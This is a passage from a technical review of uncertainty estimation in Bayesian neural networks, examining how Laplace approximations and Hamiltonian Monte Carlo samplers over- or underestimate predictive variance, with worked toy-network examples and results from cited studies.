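Their later experiments show how strongly confidence on unfamiliar images can depend on the prior precision. In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), they treated only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier as uncertain and tested it on images from six other datasets. Average confidence on these outliers was 74.2% for the plain network, 70.7% with the prior precision from weight decay, and 42.8% after they tuned the prior precision on outlier images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, the classifier wrongly accepted 48.5% of outliers with the weight-decay value and 23.7% with the tuned one.

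There are two standard ways to choose α without retraining, and each has a weakness. One is to maximise the likelihood of held-out validation data. Kristiadi and colleagues object that validation data lie close to the training data, so they provide little information about the variance far away. They add a reward for low confidence on a second set of inputs, for which they used random noise. On a task with two CIFAR-10 classes, this cut the confidence on greatly magnified noise images from 98.9% to 50.6%, and on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The resulting variance far from the training data depends partly on the user's choice of these inputs and how heavily to weigh them.

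The other way is to maximise the model evidence, the probability of the training data after averaging over the weights. Under the Laplace approximation its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−½ [α‖ŵ‖² + Σᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/α)]

where the λᵢ are the curvatures of the GGN. The first term favours a small α, the second a large one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = γ/‖ŵ‖², with γ = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Here γ counts the directions that the data determine: each strongly curved direction contributes nearly 1 and each flat one contributes 0.

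In the two-weight network γ is close to 1, so choosing α by the evidence gives α ≈ 0.5 at (1, 1), where ‖ŵ‖² = 2, and α ≈ 0.01 at (10, 0.1), where ‖ŵ‖² is about 100. The sampled variance is then about 2 at both points. This choice of α removes the dependence on scale, at least in this small network, but the variance is still two hundred times too large. The formula also makes α depend on the length of the weight vector, which means little if training stopped in an arbitrary place.

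### Endpoints that are not modes

Deep networks almost never reach a minimum of their loss. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects the linearised variance.

The covariance is still valid in a sense, because Immer's derivation of the GGN Gaussian from a linear model does not require the expansion point to be a minimum. But if it is not a minimum, the linear model's best weights differ from the network's, so putting the network's weights into the evidence formula gives the wrong ‖ŵ‖². If that value is too large, α comes out too small and the error bars too wide. On a small regression problem, Antorán and colleagues got error bars wider than the spread of the targets.

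Their correction keeps the trained network for the predictions and derivatives, but refits the linear model, whose loss has a single minimum, and uses the refitted weights in the evidence. All the methods they compared made the same mean predictions, so differences in negative log-likelihood come only from the variance. For a 46,000-weight residual network on MNIST, with one shared α, the correction lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.252 to 0.017. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.570 to 0.190, and a simplified form of the linear model lowered it to 0.112.

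Training for longer instead of applying the correction made the problem worse. Antorán and colleagues measured the distance between the predictive distributions with and without the correction at several stages of training, and the distance grew as training went on.

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive k therefore leaves the output unchanged. But a smaller k always reduces the weight decay penalty, so a normalised network with weight decay has no minimum and, strictly, no MAP estimate. During training, gradient noise increases the scale of these weights and weight decay reduces it. The scale at which the two effects balance depends on the learning rate and the batch size, so two runs could learn the same function and still get different error bars.

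Linearising does not remove this dependence. By the rule for rescaled weights, multiplying the normalised weights by k has the same effect as multiplying their prior precision by k². With α fixed, doubling their scale therefore quarters the variance they contribute in flat directions. Using the evidence to choose one shared α does not solve this, because the same α also applies to weights whose scale has not changed. Antorán and colleagues showed that the error bars change with k in a small network with two hidden layers.

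They proved that giving each normalised group its own prior precision, chosen by the corrected evidence, makes the linearised variance independent of k. In practice, separate precisions changed the negative log-likelihood only slightly for most of the normalised classifiers, but improved it from −1.793 to −2.240 for an image-reconstruction network and worsened it for a small residual network without normalisation layers.

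### Negative curvature and damping

Stopping training away from a mode causes more trouble with the exact Hessian than with the GGN. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes that a neural network's Hessian generally has some negative eigenvalues. If training the two-weight network stops at two equal weights whose product is the slope s, the exact curvature in the flat direction is 100(1 − s) + 0.1, which is negative when s overshoots 1 by more than 0.001.

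| Slope where training stopped | Curvature in the flat direction | Sampled variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 1.1 | about 0.4 |
| 0.999 (the MAP estimate) | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 1.000 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 1.001 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.010 | −0.9 | no valid Gaussian |

The posterior standard deviation of the slope is 0.1, so the slopes in the table span a fifth of a standard deviation. A user would see no difference between the five networks' predictions. The GGN gives a variance of about 10 in the flat direction in every row.

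A common repair for a Hessian with negative eigenvalues is damping, which adds a constant ε to the curvature in every direction before inverting. *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* (2024) writes its Laplace approximation in this form. The user can choose any ε larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. In the last row of the table, ε = 1 raises the curvature to 0.1 and gives a sampled variance of 50, while ε = 2 raises it to 1.1 and gives a variance of 0.4. Doubling a constant introduced for numerical reasons therefore reduces the variance by a factor of more than 100.

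Damping is mathematically the same as raising the prior precision by ε after training, so in weakly curved directions the variance may be determined by ε rather than by the data.

*A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) made a damped posterior practical for large trained networks. It approximates each layer's curvature matrix by a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, so each eigenvalue of the approximation is the product of one eigenvalue from each smaller matrix. The smaller matrices are each multiplied by √N, where N is the number of observations, and damping then adds √τ to the eigenvalues of both, where τ has the same role as α.

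Adding √τ to both factors reduces the variance more than adding τ to their product. Suppose the two eigenvalues are 100 and 0, and τ = 0.1. Their product is zero, so the direction is flat, and adding τ to the product would give a variance of 10, which is the prior variance. Adding √τ to each eigenvalue instead gives a precision of (100 + 0.316) × 0.316, or about 32, and a variance of about 0.03. A direction can therefore lose nearly all of its prior variance because one of its two eigenvalues is large.

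Practitioners also tune N and τ. Setting N above the true number of observations counts each observation more than once and narrows the Gaussian further. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection* (2020) describes an automatic search over both numbers that removes the regions where the approximation underfits. This can produce a useful predictor, but a small variance near the training data is then no evidence that the original curvature was right, because the search was set up to make that variance small.

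### Hidden units with no effect on the output

A user can also change the variance by adding hidden units that don't affect the network's output. In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig add such units to a trained network by setting their outgoing weights to zero. The derivative of the output with respect to an outgoing weight is the unit's activation, which is generally not zero, so each new weight adds an entry to J(x) and a row and column to the GGN.

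The one-weight network f(x) = w·x has a variance of 9/100.1, or about 0.09, at x = 3. Adding a unit that computes ReLU(x − 2), with an outgoing weight of zero, leaves the function unchanged. All the data are at x = 1, where the unit outputs zero, so the data add no curvature for the new outgoing weight and it keeps its prior variance of 10. At x = 3 the unit outputs 1, and the linearised variance rises from 0.09 to 10.09. Multiplying the unit's incoming weight and bias by ten raises the variance to about 1,000, again without changing the function.

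The linearised variance at x = 1 stays the same, but the sampled variance rises from 0.01 to about 69 because sampling also perturbs the unit's incoming weight and bias. In many samples, the unit is active at x = 1 and its outgoing weight is no longer zero, so it contributes to the output.

Adding a unit should change the true predictive variance too, because the larger network is a different model that can represent more functions. The problem is that the Laplace variance depends on the particular incoming weights the user gave the unit, whereas the true posterior averages over all their possible values.

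Kristiadi and colleagues use this freedom to train the incoming weights so that uncertainty is low on validation data and high on outliers. Training took about twenty seconds for 512 units. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error of a last-layer Laplace approximation fell from 10.9% to 7.5%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. On MNIST, average confidence on outliers fell from 78.7% to 46.0%, but calibration error on ordinary digits rose from 12.6% to 14.8%.

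They also proved that, if the covariance is diagonal, adding units cannot lower the linearised variance of a network with one output. The same holds with the full GGN, for a reason that also explains what happens when a user leaves weights out.

### Shortcuts that remove variance

Many approximations to the full covariance matrix reduce the variance. A sub-network Laplace approximation treats some weights as uncertain and fixes the others at their trained values. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* proves that every method of this kind gives a variance no larger than that of the full linearised approximation, and that adding weights to the subset never widens the gap. The theorem holds for any choice of subset, but it concerns an idealised variance, averaged over inputs like those in training.

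Fixing a weight means treating its value as known exactly. In a Gaussian linear model, this can reduce the variance of a prediction or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. Adding units introduces more uncertain weights, so it can never reduce the variance. In the example with the extra unit, fixing its outgoing weight by leaving it out of the subset brings the variance at x = 3 from 10.09 back to 0.09.

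Truncated Lanczos methods lose variance in a less visible way. The Lanczos algorithm multiplies a large matrix by vectors, and after m steps it gives an approximate inverse that covers m directions. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) points out that this inverse gives every other direction a variance of exactly zero. The method tends to find large curvatures first, so the directions it leaves out include those with the smallest curvature, where the variance should be largest. These low-curvature directions are usually the great majority. For example, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a few large eigenvalues in the first layer of an image generator, with most of the others near zero.

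Some methods assign zero variance to directions whose curvature they did not compute, but Roy and colleagues used the full prior variance in their MNIST experiment. Two programs could therefore compute the same curvatures and make opposite errors, one understating the variance and the other overstating it. Fifen and colleagues instead use random test vectors to estimate the average variance of the unexplored directions, then assign that average to each of them after a correction at the boundary. On a clothing-image classifier with 11,878 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, their method's negative log-likelihood and calibration error matched the exact results within standard errors.

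These biases are measured against the full Laplace approximation, which may itself be far too wide. In the two-weight network, fixing w₂ = 1 and sampling only w₁ gives the correct variance of 0.01, because it removes the flat direction, which had added 50. A diagonal approximation, which ignores the correlation between the weights, gives a sampled variance of 0.02, which is also close. But it doubles the linearised variance from 0.01 to 0.02, so a shortcut that narrows the spread of each weight can still widen the linearised predictions.

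This may be why crude versions do so well in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a comparison by Daxberger and colleagues in which diagonal and last-layer approximations often predicted as well as or better than more faithful ones. It concludes that the exact structure of the covariance matters less than one might expect. Roy and colleagues suggest a more specific reason, that smaller models suffer less from reparameterisation. The two-weight calculation supports them, but it also shows that a good score on inputs like the training data cannot reveal variance that is missing elsewhere, such as the 10 that disappeared at x = 3.

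The table below lists the choices by their effect on the variance. "Near the data" means at or close to the training inputs.

| Choice | Effect on the variance | Does linearising remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling weights between layers | Up or down; 50 to 0.03 in the two-weight network | Largely near the data, not elsewhere |
| Lowering α after training | Up, most of all in flat directions | No, though the growth is slower |
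| Choosing α by the evidence at an endpoint that is not a mode | Up or down | No; refitting the linear model corrects it |
| Enlarging normalised weights at a fixed α | Down | No; separate prior precisions chosen by the corrected evidence do |
| Using the exact Hessian at an endpoint that is not a mode | Up, down or undefined | Not by itself; the GGN avoids negative curvature |
| Increasing the damping | Down | No |
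| Adding hidden units with zero outgoing weights | Up, or unchanged, for the full linearised variance | No |
| Treating only a sub-network as uncertain | Down, or unchanged, relative to the full linearised variance | No |
| Giving uncomputed Lanczos directions zero variance | Down | No |
| Ignoring correlations between weights | Down for each weight, up or down for predictions | No |

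## Why do Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and its minibatch variants give unreliable variances?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can follow a curved posterior, whereas the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network and so leaves the curve along a straight line. But the proof that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the right variance assumes an infinitely long chain. A real run stops after a finite number of draws, and its variance may be far too small or far too large, depending mostly on how the step size compares with the curvature of the posterior.

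### Step size and the steepest direction

On a quadratic surface with curvature λ, each leapfrog step applies the same linear rule to the position and momentum. Repeating the rule keeps the particle on an ellipse only if the step size ε is below 2/√λ. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. In the one-weight network, λ is 100.1, so the limit is just under 0.2. With ε = 0.25, the distance from the centre grows about fourfold per step, or about a millionfold in ten steps.

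The proposal from such a trajectory has an enormous energy, so HMC's accept-or-reject step rejects it and records the old weight again. If HMC rejects every proposal, the chain never moves and the estimated variance is zero. A sampler without this step keeps the runaway weight, and its variance grows without limit.

Leaving out the accept-or-reject step also inflates the variance below the stability limit. Leapfrog then follows the contours of a slightly shallower bowl, with curvature λ(1 − ε²λ/4), so the sampler settles on a variance of

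1 / [λ(1 − ε²λ/4)]

For the one-weight network, where the correct variance is 0.0100, this gives the following values.

| Step size ε | Variance without the accept-or-reject step |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| 0.05 | 0.0107 |
| 0.10 | 0.0133 |
| 0.15 | 0.0229 |
| 0.19 | 0.103 |
| 0.20 | no limit |

The curvature of a neural network's posterior also varies from point to point. In the two-weight network, the largest curvature at a point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 is about 100(w₁² + w₂²). At (1, 1) this is 200, which limits the step size to about 0.14. At (5, 0.2) it is about 2,500, which lowers the limit to 0.04. Both points give the same line, and about 6% of the posterior lies at least as far out along the arms of the hyperbola as (5, 0.2).

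Suppose a user tunes the sampler near (1, 1) and chooses ε = 0.1. Leapfrog is then stable only where the larger weight is below about 1.9, a region that holds roughly half of the posterior. A trajectory that goes further into an arm builds up a large energy error, and the sampler usually rejects it. The method is still correct in the long run, because a chain that does enter an arm gets stuck there long enough to make up for its rare visits. In a short run, though, the chain may never enter one. A chain confined to the stable region would estimate each weight's mean square as 1.3, when the true value is about 4.

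This error does not affect predictions in the two-weight network, where only the product of the weights matters, but it does affect them in a network such as f(x) = w₁·tanh(w₂x). The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1.31, 1) and (5.07, 0.2) both predict 1 at x = 1, but at x = 3 they predict 1.3 and 2.7, respectively. With the same data as before, the step limit is about 0.21 at (1.31, 1) and 0.04 at (5.07, 0.2). A chain with ε = 0.1 would therefore rarely reach weights like (5.07, 0.2), and it would understate the variance at x = 3 even if it got the variance at x = 1 right.

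Without the accept-or-reject step, the same ε = 0.1 instead makes the trajectory run off to infinity. At (5, 0.2) in the two-weight network, a small displacement across the arm grows about 23-fold per step, and the growth speeds up because the curvature increases further from the hyperbola.

### Trajectory length and the flattest direction

The steepest direction limits the step size, while the flattest direction determines how far the particle has to travel. To get an independent draw in a direction with curvature λ_min, the particle needs about a quarter of a period, (π/2)/√λ_min. Dividing this by the largest stable step gives the smallest possible number of steps:

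(π/4)·√(λ_max/λ_min)

In the two-weight network, the prior gives the flat direction a curvature of 0.1, so one trajectory needs at least 35 steps with the step-size limit at (1, 1) and at least 124 with the limit at (5, 0.2). If the trajectory is much shorter, HMC behaves like a random walk again, and successive draws stay close together.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same reasoning for large networks. They argued that the prior sets the scale of most directions, and chose a trajectory length of π/2 times the prior standard deviation, which is a quarter period under the prior alone. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the prior variance was 1/5, so the length was 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step required a gradient over all 40,960 training images. They drew 240 samples from each of three chains after discarding 50, which took more than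 60 million passes through the data on 512 TPU devices. Most earlier HMC studies of neural networks had used no more than 100 steps per trajectory.

Taking larger steps could not save much computation, because it lowered the acceptance rate. In a test of 50 iterations, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% at a step size of 0.00001 to 46.3% at 0.00005, 22.2% at 0.0001 and 12.5% at 0.0005. The usual ReLU activations had already been replaced with a smooth alternative, which made the surface easier to follow and raised acceptance rates.

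The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that sets the trajectory length automatically by extending each path until it starts to turn back. In practice, software caps the number of steps. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the network and the dataset, and found that NUTS was always close to the default cap of 1,024 gradient evaluations per sample. A path that reaches the cap has not yet turned back, so it may be too short to explore the flattest directions.

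### Modes, symmetries and starting points

The two-weight posterior has a second branch around (−1, −1). To get there from (1, 1), a particle must pass through a point where the product of the weights is zero, and the potential energy there is at least 50. The chance that a newly drawn momentum supplies enough energy is e^(−49.9), or about 2 in 10²². The chain therefore stays on one branch in any feasible run. Its samples have a variance of about 1.9 for each weight, while the full posterior variance is about 4.

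The predictions are not affected, because the two branches contain the same functions. Larger networks have many more copies. Swapping two hidden units in a layer does not change the function a network computes, and neither does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. A single layer of 50 tanh units therefore has 50!·2⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹, equivalent versions of a typical weight setting, and a sampler needs to visit only one of them.

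When modes contain different functions, chains that cannot move between them can give the wrong variance. Suppose 99% of the posterior belongs to networks that predict 0 at some input, and 1% to networks that predict 2. The difference between the groups contributes about 0.04 to the predictive variance. A chain that stays in the larger group misses this contribution. Running two chains from different starting points can give a larger error. If one chain lands in each group and stays there, pooling their draws gives each group half the weight and raises the contribution to 1, about 25 times too large. The weight of each mode then depends on how often starting points fall into it, which need not match its posterior probability.

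How much this matters in practice is an open question. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. They concluded that connected regions of the posterior contain quite different functions, so a single chain can reach these functions without jumping between isolated modes.

Even with one mode, a bad starting point can distort the variance. If the one-weight chain starts at w = 4, an ordinary draw from the prior, keeping that point among a thousand otherwise good draws adds 3²/1000 = 0.009 to a variance of 0.01. Users therefore discard the early draws, called the burn-in, and usually choose how many by watching some quantity until it stops drifting. Izmailov and colleagues saw no drift in accuracy or likelihood on a film-review classifier after 10 iterations, but on CIFAR-10 a slow improvement continued for about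 50. That burn-in took 3.5 million gradient evaluations per chain before they kept any draws.

A chain's errors can also level off before the chain reaches equilibrium. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) sampled fully connected ReLU networks that classified images as cars or planes, with 500 training images, 200 units per layer and a noise variance of 0.01. With five hidden layers or fewer, the chains settled as expected. With six or more, the training and test errors first fluctuated around steady values, as they would at equilibrium. After a long time, both errors suddenly dropped to a lower level and stayed there.

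The plateau lasted a few hundred iterations with NUTS and up to millions of updates with other samplers. Baglioni and colleagues found it with four algorithms that explore the posterior differently. Only NUTS used momentum, and one of the other three did not use gradients in its proposals, so the plateau seems to come from the posterior itself. The drop also became more pronounced when they enlarged the network and the dataset together. The errors they measured include the spread of the predictions, so a run that ends on the plateau gives a different predictive distribution from the one it would eventually reach, and the user cannot tell this from its trace.

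### Too few independent draws

Suppose now that the chain has reached the right distribution. The variance it reports is still an estimate from a limited number of draws. For n independent Gaussian draws, the sample variance s² satisfies the rule that (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its relative standard error is therefore

√(2/(n − 1))

The error is 47% for 10 draws, 10% for 200 and 4.5% for 1,000. Reaching 1% takes about 20,000 draws. These figures do not depend on how large the network or the variance is. Heavy tails increase the error, which about doubles if the predictions have an excess kurtosis of 6, as an exponential distribution does.

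Means converge faster than these figures suggest, which can hide the problem. With 10 draws, the mean prediction has a standard error of about a third of the posterior standard deviation, which may be small compared with the observation noise. But the error bar around it could easily be 25% too narrow or too wide.

The n in the formula is the number of independent draws, so correlated draws count for less. Sommer and colleagues put the effective sample size of earlier NUTS runs on neural networks at around 10% of the number of draws. A chain of 1,000 draws would then count as 100 independent draws, and the variance would have a relative error of 14%. The compute-intensive runs of Izmailov and colleagues produced 720 CIFAR-10 samples, which would give an error of 5% if they were independent and more if they were correlated. Under the same assumption of independence, the chains of 40 samples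 they used to compare priors would give at least 23%.

The effective sample size for the mean is only a rough guide to how precisely the draws estimate the variance. In a simple Gaussian chain where successive draws have correlation ρ, their squared deviations from the mean have correlation ρ². If ρ is −0.5, which can happen when trajectories carry the particle to the other side of the centre, N draws estimate the mean as precisely as 3N independent draws would, but estimate the variance only as precisely as 0.6N independent draws.

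Positive correlation between draws also biases the sample variance downward. A slow chain explores only part of the posterior, so its sample variance is too low by a fraction of about 1/n_eff on average, where n_eff is the effective sample size for the mean. If a long chain has an effective sample size of only 10, its variance estimate would be about 10% too low on average, and averaging the estimates from many such chains would not remove this bias.

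### Gradients from part of the data

The simplest minibatch sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works like ordinary training with added random noise:

w ← w − h·∇Û(w) + √(2h)·ξ

Here ∇Û is the minibatch estimate of the gradient of the potential energy, h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The added noise has the right strength to spread the weights over the posterior if the gradient is exact and h is tiny. Minibatch gradients add more noise, which spreads the weights too far.

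For one weight with curvature λ and gradient noise of variance s², the resulting variance is

(1/λ) · (1 + hs²/2) / (1 − hλ/2)

The error from finite steps is in the denominator, and the error from the minibatch is in the numerator. In the one-weight network, batches of 10 observations sampled with replacement give s² = 1,000. With h = 0.001, finite steps alone would raise the variance by 5%, but with minibatch noise as well, the variance is 58% above the correct value. Making h ten times smaller cuts the excess to 5.5%, but the chain needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

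In a network with several weights, the gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. For the two-weight network, all of the noise is along (w₂, w₁), the direction in which the product changes fastest, and the flat direction gets none. The noise variance is 1,000(w₁² + w₂²), which is 2,000 at (1, 1) and about 25,000 at (5, 0.2). A minibatch sampler can therefore get its excess variance from the directions the data determine best, whereas the sampled Laplace predictive gets it from directions the data do not determine.

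Stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum, along with friction that removes the energy that noisy gradients add. Microcanonical Langevin samplers instead move a particle at constant speed and use the gradient only to change its direction, so gradient noise cannot speed it up. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that, in the limit of small steps, such a sampler still samples from the correct distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise depends on direction, it creates a drift that pulls the sampler away from the posterior.

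They measured the effect on three ten-dimensional distributions with known exact moments: a Gaussian with very unequal widths, the Rosenbrock distribution, which follows a curved valley, and a funnel. They added artificial gradient noise that was, on average, larger than the true gradient. The noise was either equal in all directions, unequal across coordinates, unequal and correlated, or correlated with a strength that also changed with position. The table gives the squared error in the mean of θ², divided by the variance of θ², where θ is a coordinate of the distribution. Lower is better.

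| Distribution | Noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Equal | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Gaussian | Unequal | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Gaussian | Correlated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Gaussian | Position-dependent | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| Rosenbrock | Equal | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Rosenbrock | Unequal | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.046 |
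| Rosenbrock | Correlated | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.265 | 0.070 |
| Rosenbrock | Position-dependent | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Funnel | Equal | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Funnel | Unequal | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.283 | 0.042 |
| Funnel | Correlated | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.453 | 0.004 |
| Funnel | Position-dependent | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

With exact gradients, the microcanonical sampler's bias was 0.004 or less on all three. For a Gaussian centred on zero, a squared bias of b² means the variance is wrong by a fraction √(2b²). SGLD's 0.184 therefore corresponds to an error of about 60%, and the microcanonical sampler's 0.502 to about 100%. Because the measure is squared, it can't be used to tell whether the samplers spread too widely or too narrowly.

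The last column shows a correction that rescales each coordinate by a running estimate of its gradient noise. It reduced the microcanonical sampler's bias in eight of the nine cases with direction-dependent noise, but it cannot in general correct for correlations between weights. For example, at (1, 1) in the two-weight network, both weights have equally noisy gradients, so the rescaling changes nothing even though all the noise lies along one diagonal.

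These distributions are not neural networks, and the noise was deliberately severe. Izmailov and colleagues used a real network on CIFAR-10 to compare the class probabilities from minibatch samplers with those from HMC. On a scale from 0 to 1, SGLD's probabilities differed from HMC's by 0.110 on average, while one HMC chain differed from the other two by 0.074. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, but an SGHMC variant with rescaled steps was slightly more confident, so the error can go in either direction.

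Minibatch samplers can also diverge. On a ResNet-7 image classifier with 428,000 weights, Sommer and colleagues found no fixed or gradually decreasing step size that kept either microcanonical version from diverging, and rescaling the noise did not help. They then added a check on the energy, which should stay constant along the path. If the energy changes by more than the estimated 98th percentile of its recent changes, the sampler returns to its previous position and restarts with zero momentum. With this check and an automatic step size, the sampler was competitive with SGHMC.

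SGHMC was stable on the ResNet-7 but not on a small language model with 10.8 million weights. Sommer and colleagues tried step sizes spanning four orders of magnitude on this model, and SGHMC's predictions deteriorated drastically when the step size was poorly chosen. The corrected microcanonical sampler improved on the trained starting network at every step size they tried.

### Can a sampler do without the accept-or-reject step?

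The energy check uses a fixed cut-off, so it removes only the worst steps. It does not replace HMC's accept-or-reject step, which accepts proposals with a probability chosen to make the posterior the exact stationary distribution. Izmailov and colleagues count gradient noise and the lack of this correction as the two sources of bias in minibatch samplers.

In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer and colleagues defend leaving out the Metropolis correction even when a sampler uses the full dataset. With the correction, the acceptance rate falls exponentially with the squared energy error, which grows in proportion to the number of weights and, for leapfrog, to the fourth power of the step size. A network with 10,000 times as many similar weights therefore needs steps ten times smaller to keep the same acceptance rate, so the chain takes longer to move away from a bad starting point and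 yields fewer independent draws. They argue that without the correction, a modest reduction in step size makes the discretisation error negligible next to the errors from the starting point and from having few independent draws.

Sommer and Rügamer extend the argument to minibatch samplers if the step size is small enough. They accept that no one can guarantee convergence within a realistic budget, and that all minibatch samplers are highly sensitive to settings such as batch size, step size and noise level.

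The one-weight network supports their main point. With a step size at a quarter of the stability limit, leaving out the accept-or-reject step inflates the variance by less than 7%, while a variance estimate from 200 independent draws still has a random error of 10%. In a practical case, Baglioni and colleagues ran a Langevin sampler with full gradients and no accept-or-reject correction. They reduced the step size further in a representative run and found no change beyond the statistical error.

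Izmailov and colleagues' test of acceptance rates on CIFAR-10, in which they kept every proposal, partly supports this. As the step size rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the acceptance probability fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, but the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions barely changed, from −0.331 to −0.341. At a step size of 0.0005, the log-likelihood fell to −0.895. The test ran only as long as the burn-in they used elsewhere, and a stable log-likelihood does not prove that the variance is right.

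The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the step is small enough, because how small it must be depends on where the chain is. In the two-weight network, a step of 0.035 is a quarter of the limit at (1, 1), where it inflates the variance in the steep direction by about 7%. At (5, 0.2) the same step is close to the limit, and under a quadratic approximation the variance is more than four times too large. Testing the step size near the trained network would not reveal this. Longer chains reduce Monte Carlo error, but at a fixed step size they leave the discretisation error unchanged, so it eventually dominates.

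It is therefore reasonable to leave out the correction if halving the step size changes the variance by no more than its Monte Carlo error. The case for leaving it out is weaker for minibatch samplers, because gradient noise adds a second error that can be much larger than the discretisation error, as it was in the one-weight example with batches of 10.

### Where exact sampling worked

On small networks, users can keep the accept-or-reject step and still get enough independent draws. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) predicted Boston house prices with networks of 752 and 5,852 parameters. They trained each network from four random starts, which reached four different local modes, and started one NUTS chain from each mode. On both networks, the four chains converged to the same estimated noise level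 and test error, even though the smaller network's 50 tanh units alone allow about 10⁷⁹ equivalent copies of each solution.

Arnstad and colleagues compared NUTS with two samplers that move continuously, without leapfrog steps or rejected proposals. These samplers follow a simple path and change direction at random times, at a rate that depends on the posterior. They are exact if the program uses a valid upper limit on that rate, but nobody can fully verify the limit for a neural network. The ZigZag sampler moves in straight lines, with every weight changing at the same speed. It agreed with NUTS but was about 20 times less efficient per gradient on the smaller network and 50 times less efficient on the larger one. Its effective sample sizes on the larger network were between 70 and 170, which would leave a relative error of 11% to 17% in a variance.

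The Boomerang sampler moves along ellipses around a Gaussian, which Arnstad and colleagues took from a diagonal Laplace approximation at the trained weights. It worked on the smaller network, but on the larger one each chain stayed close to its starting point. The trained network had overfitted, so the noise estimate was too low. The Laplace precision grows as the estimated noise variance shrinks, so the Gaussian was too narrow, which made the sampler's orbits too narrow as well. Over five splits of the data, the sampler's 90% prediction intervals contained only 82% of the test outcomes, compared with 89% for NUTS, but its average test error was almost the same (2.75 against 2.73 for NUTS).

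The convergence check covered one split of one dataset and used the noise level and the test error, not the predictive variance at individual inputs. Four chains that agree on those two measures could still give some functions the wrong weight. Even so, the NUTS chains stopped depending on their starting points on a network with thousands of parameters, whereas the Boomerang sampler's chains still depended on theirs.

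## Is a wide posterior a computational error or a real property of the model?

An HMC chain can converge and still leave most weights spread almost as widely as the prior. In a large network, this is usually because the true posterior over the weights is that wide, not because of a sampling error. Wide uncertainty in the weights does not by itself imply equally wide uncertainty in the predictions.

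### Wide weights, narrow predictions

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study a linear network with one input, M hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M)·x

With M = 1 this is the two-weight network, and adding units does not let it represent any new functions. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance τ² and the data fix the slope at β. As M grows, the posterior variance of each weight tends to its prior variance τ², and the posterior covariance of the two weights in a unit is β/M.

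Fixing the slope removes one degree of freedom from 2M weights, which matters less as M grows. The M products must add up to β, and the units are interchangeable, so each product averages β/M. Flipping both signs in a unit changes nothing, so each weight averages zero, and the covariance of the two weights in a unit is therefore their average product, β/M.

With the data and prior of the running example (τ² = 10 and a slope close to 1), the numbers are as follows.

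| Hidden units | Variance of each weight | Correlation within a unit | Prior variance of the slope | Posterior variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 units, each weight's marginal posterior is almost the same as its prior, yet the posterior for the slope is as narrow as in the one-weight network. Each product aₘbₘ has a variance of roughly 100, so if the products were independent, their sum would have a variance of roughly 10,000. But in the posterior, when some products are high, the others are low by almost exactly the same total. This compensation is spread over so many units that the correlation between any two products is only about −0.01. A plot of one weight, or of any pair, would hardly show it.

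An approximation that kept each weight's variance but treated the weights as independent would ignore how changes in one weight offset changes in another, so its slope variance would be about 9,800 instead of 0.01.

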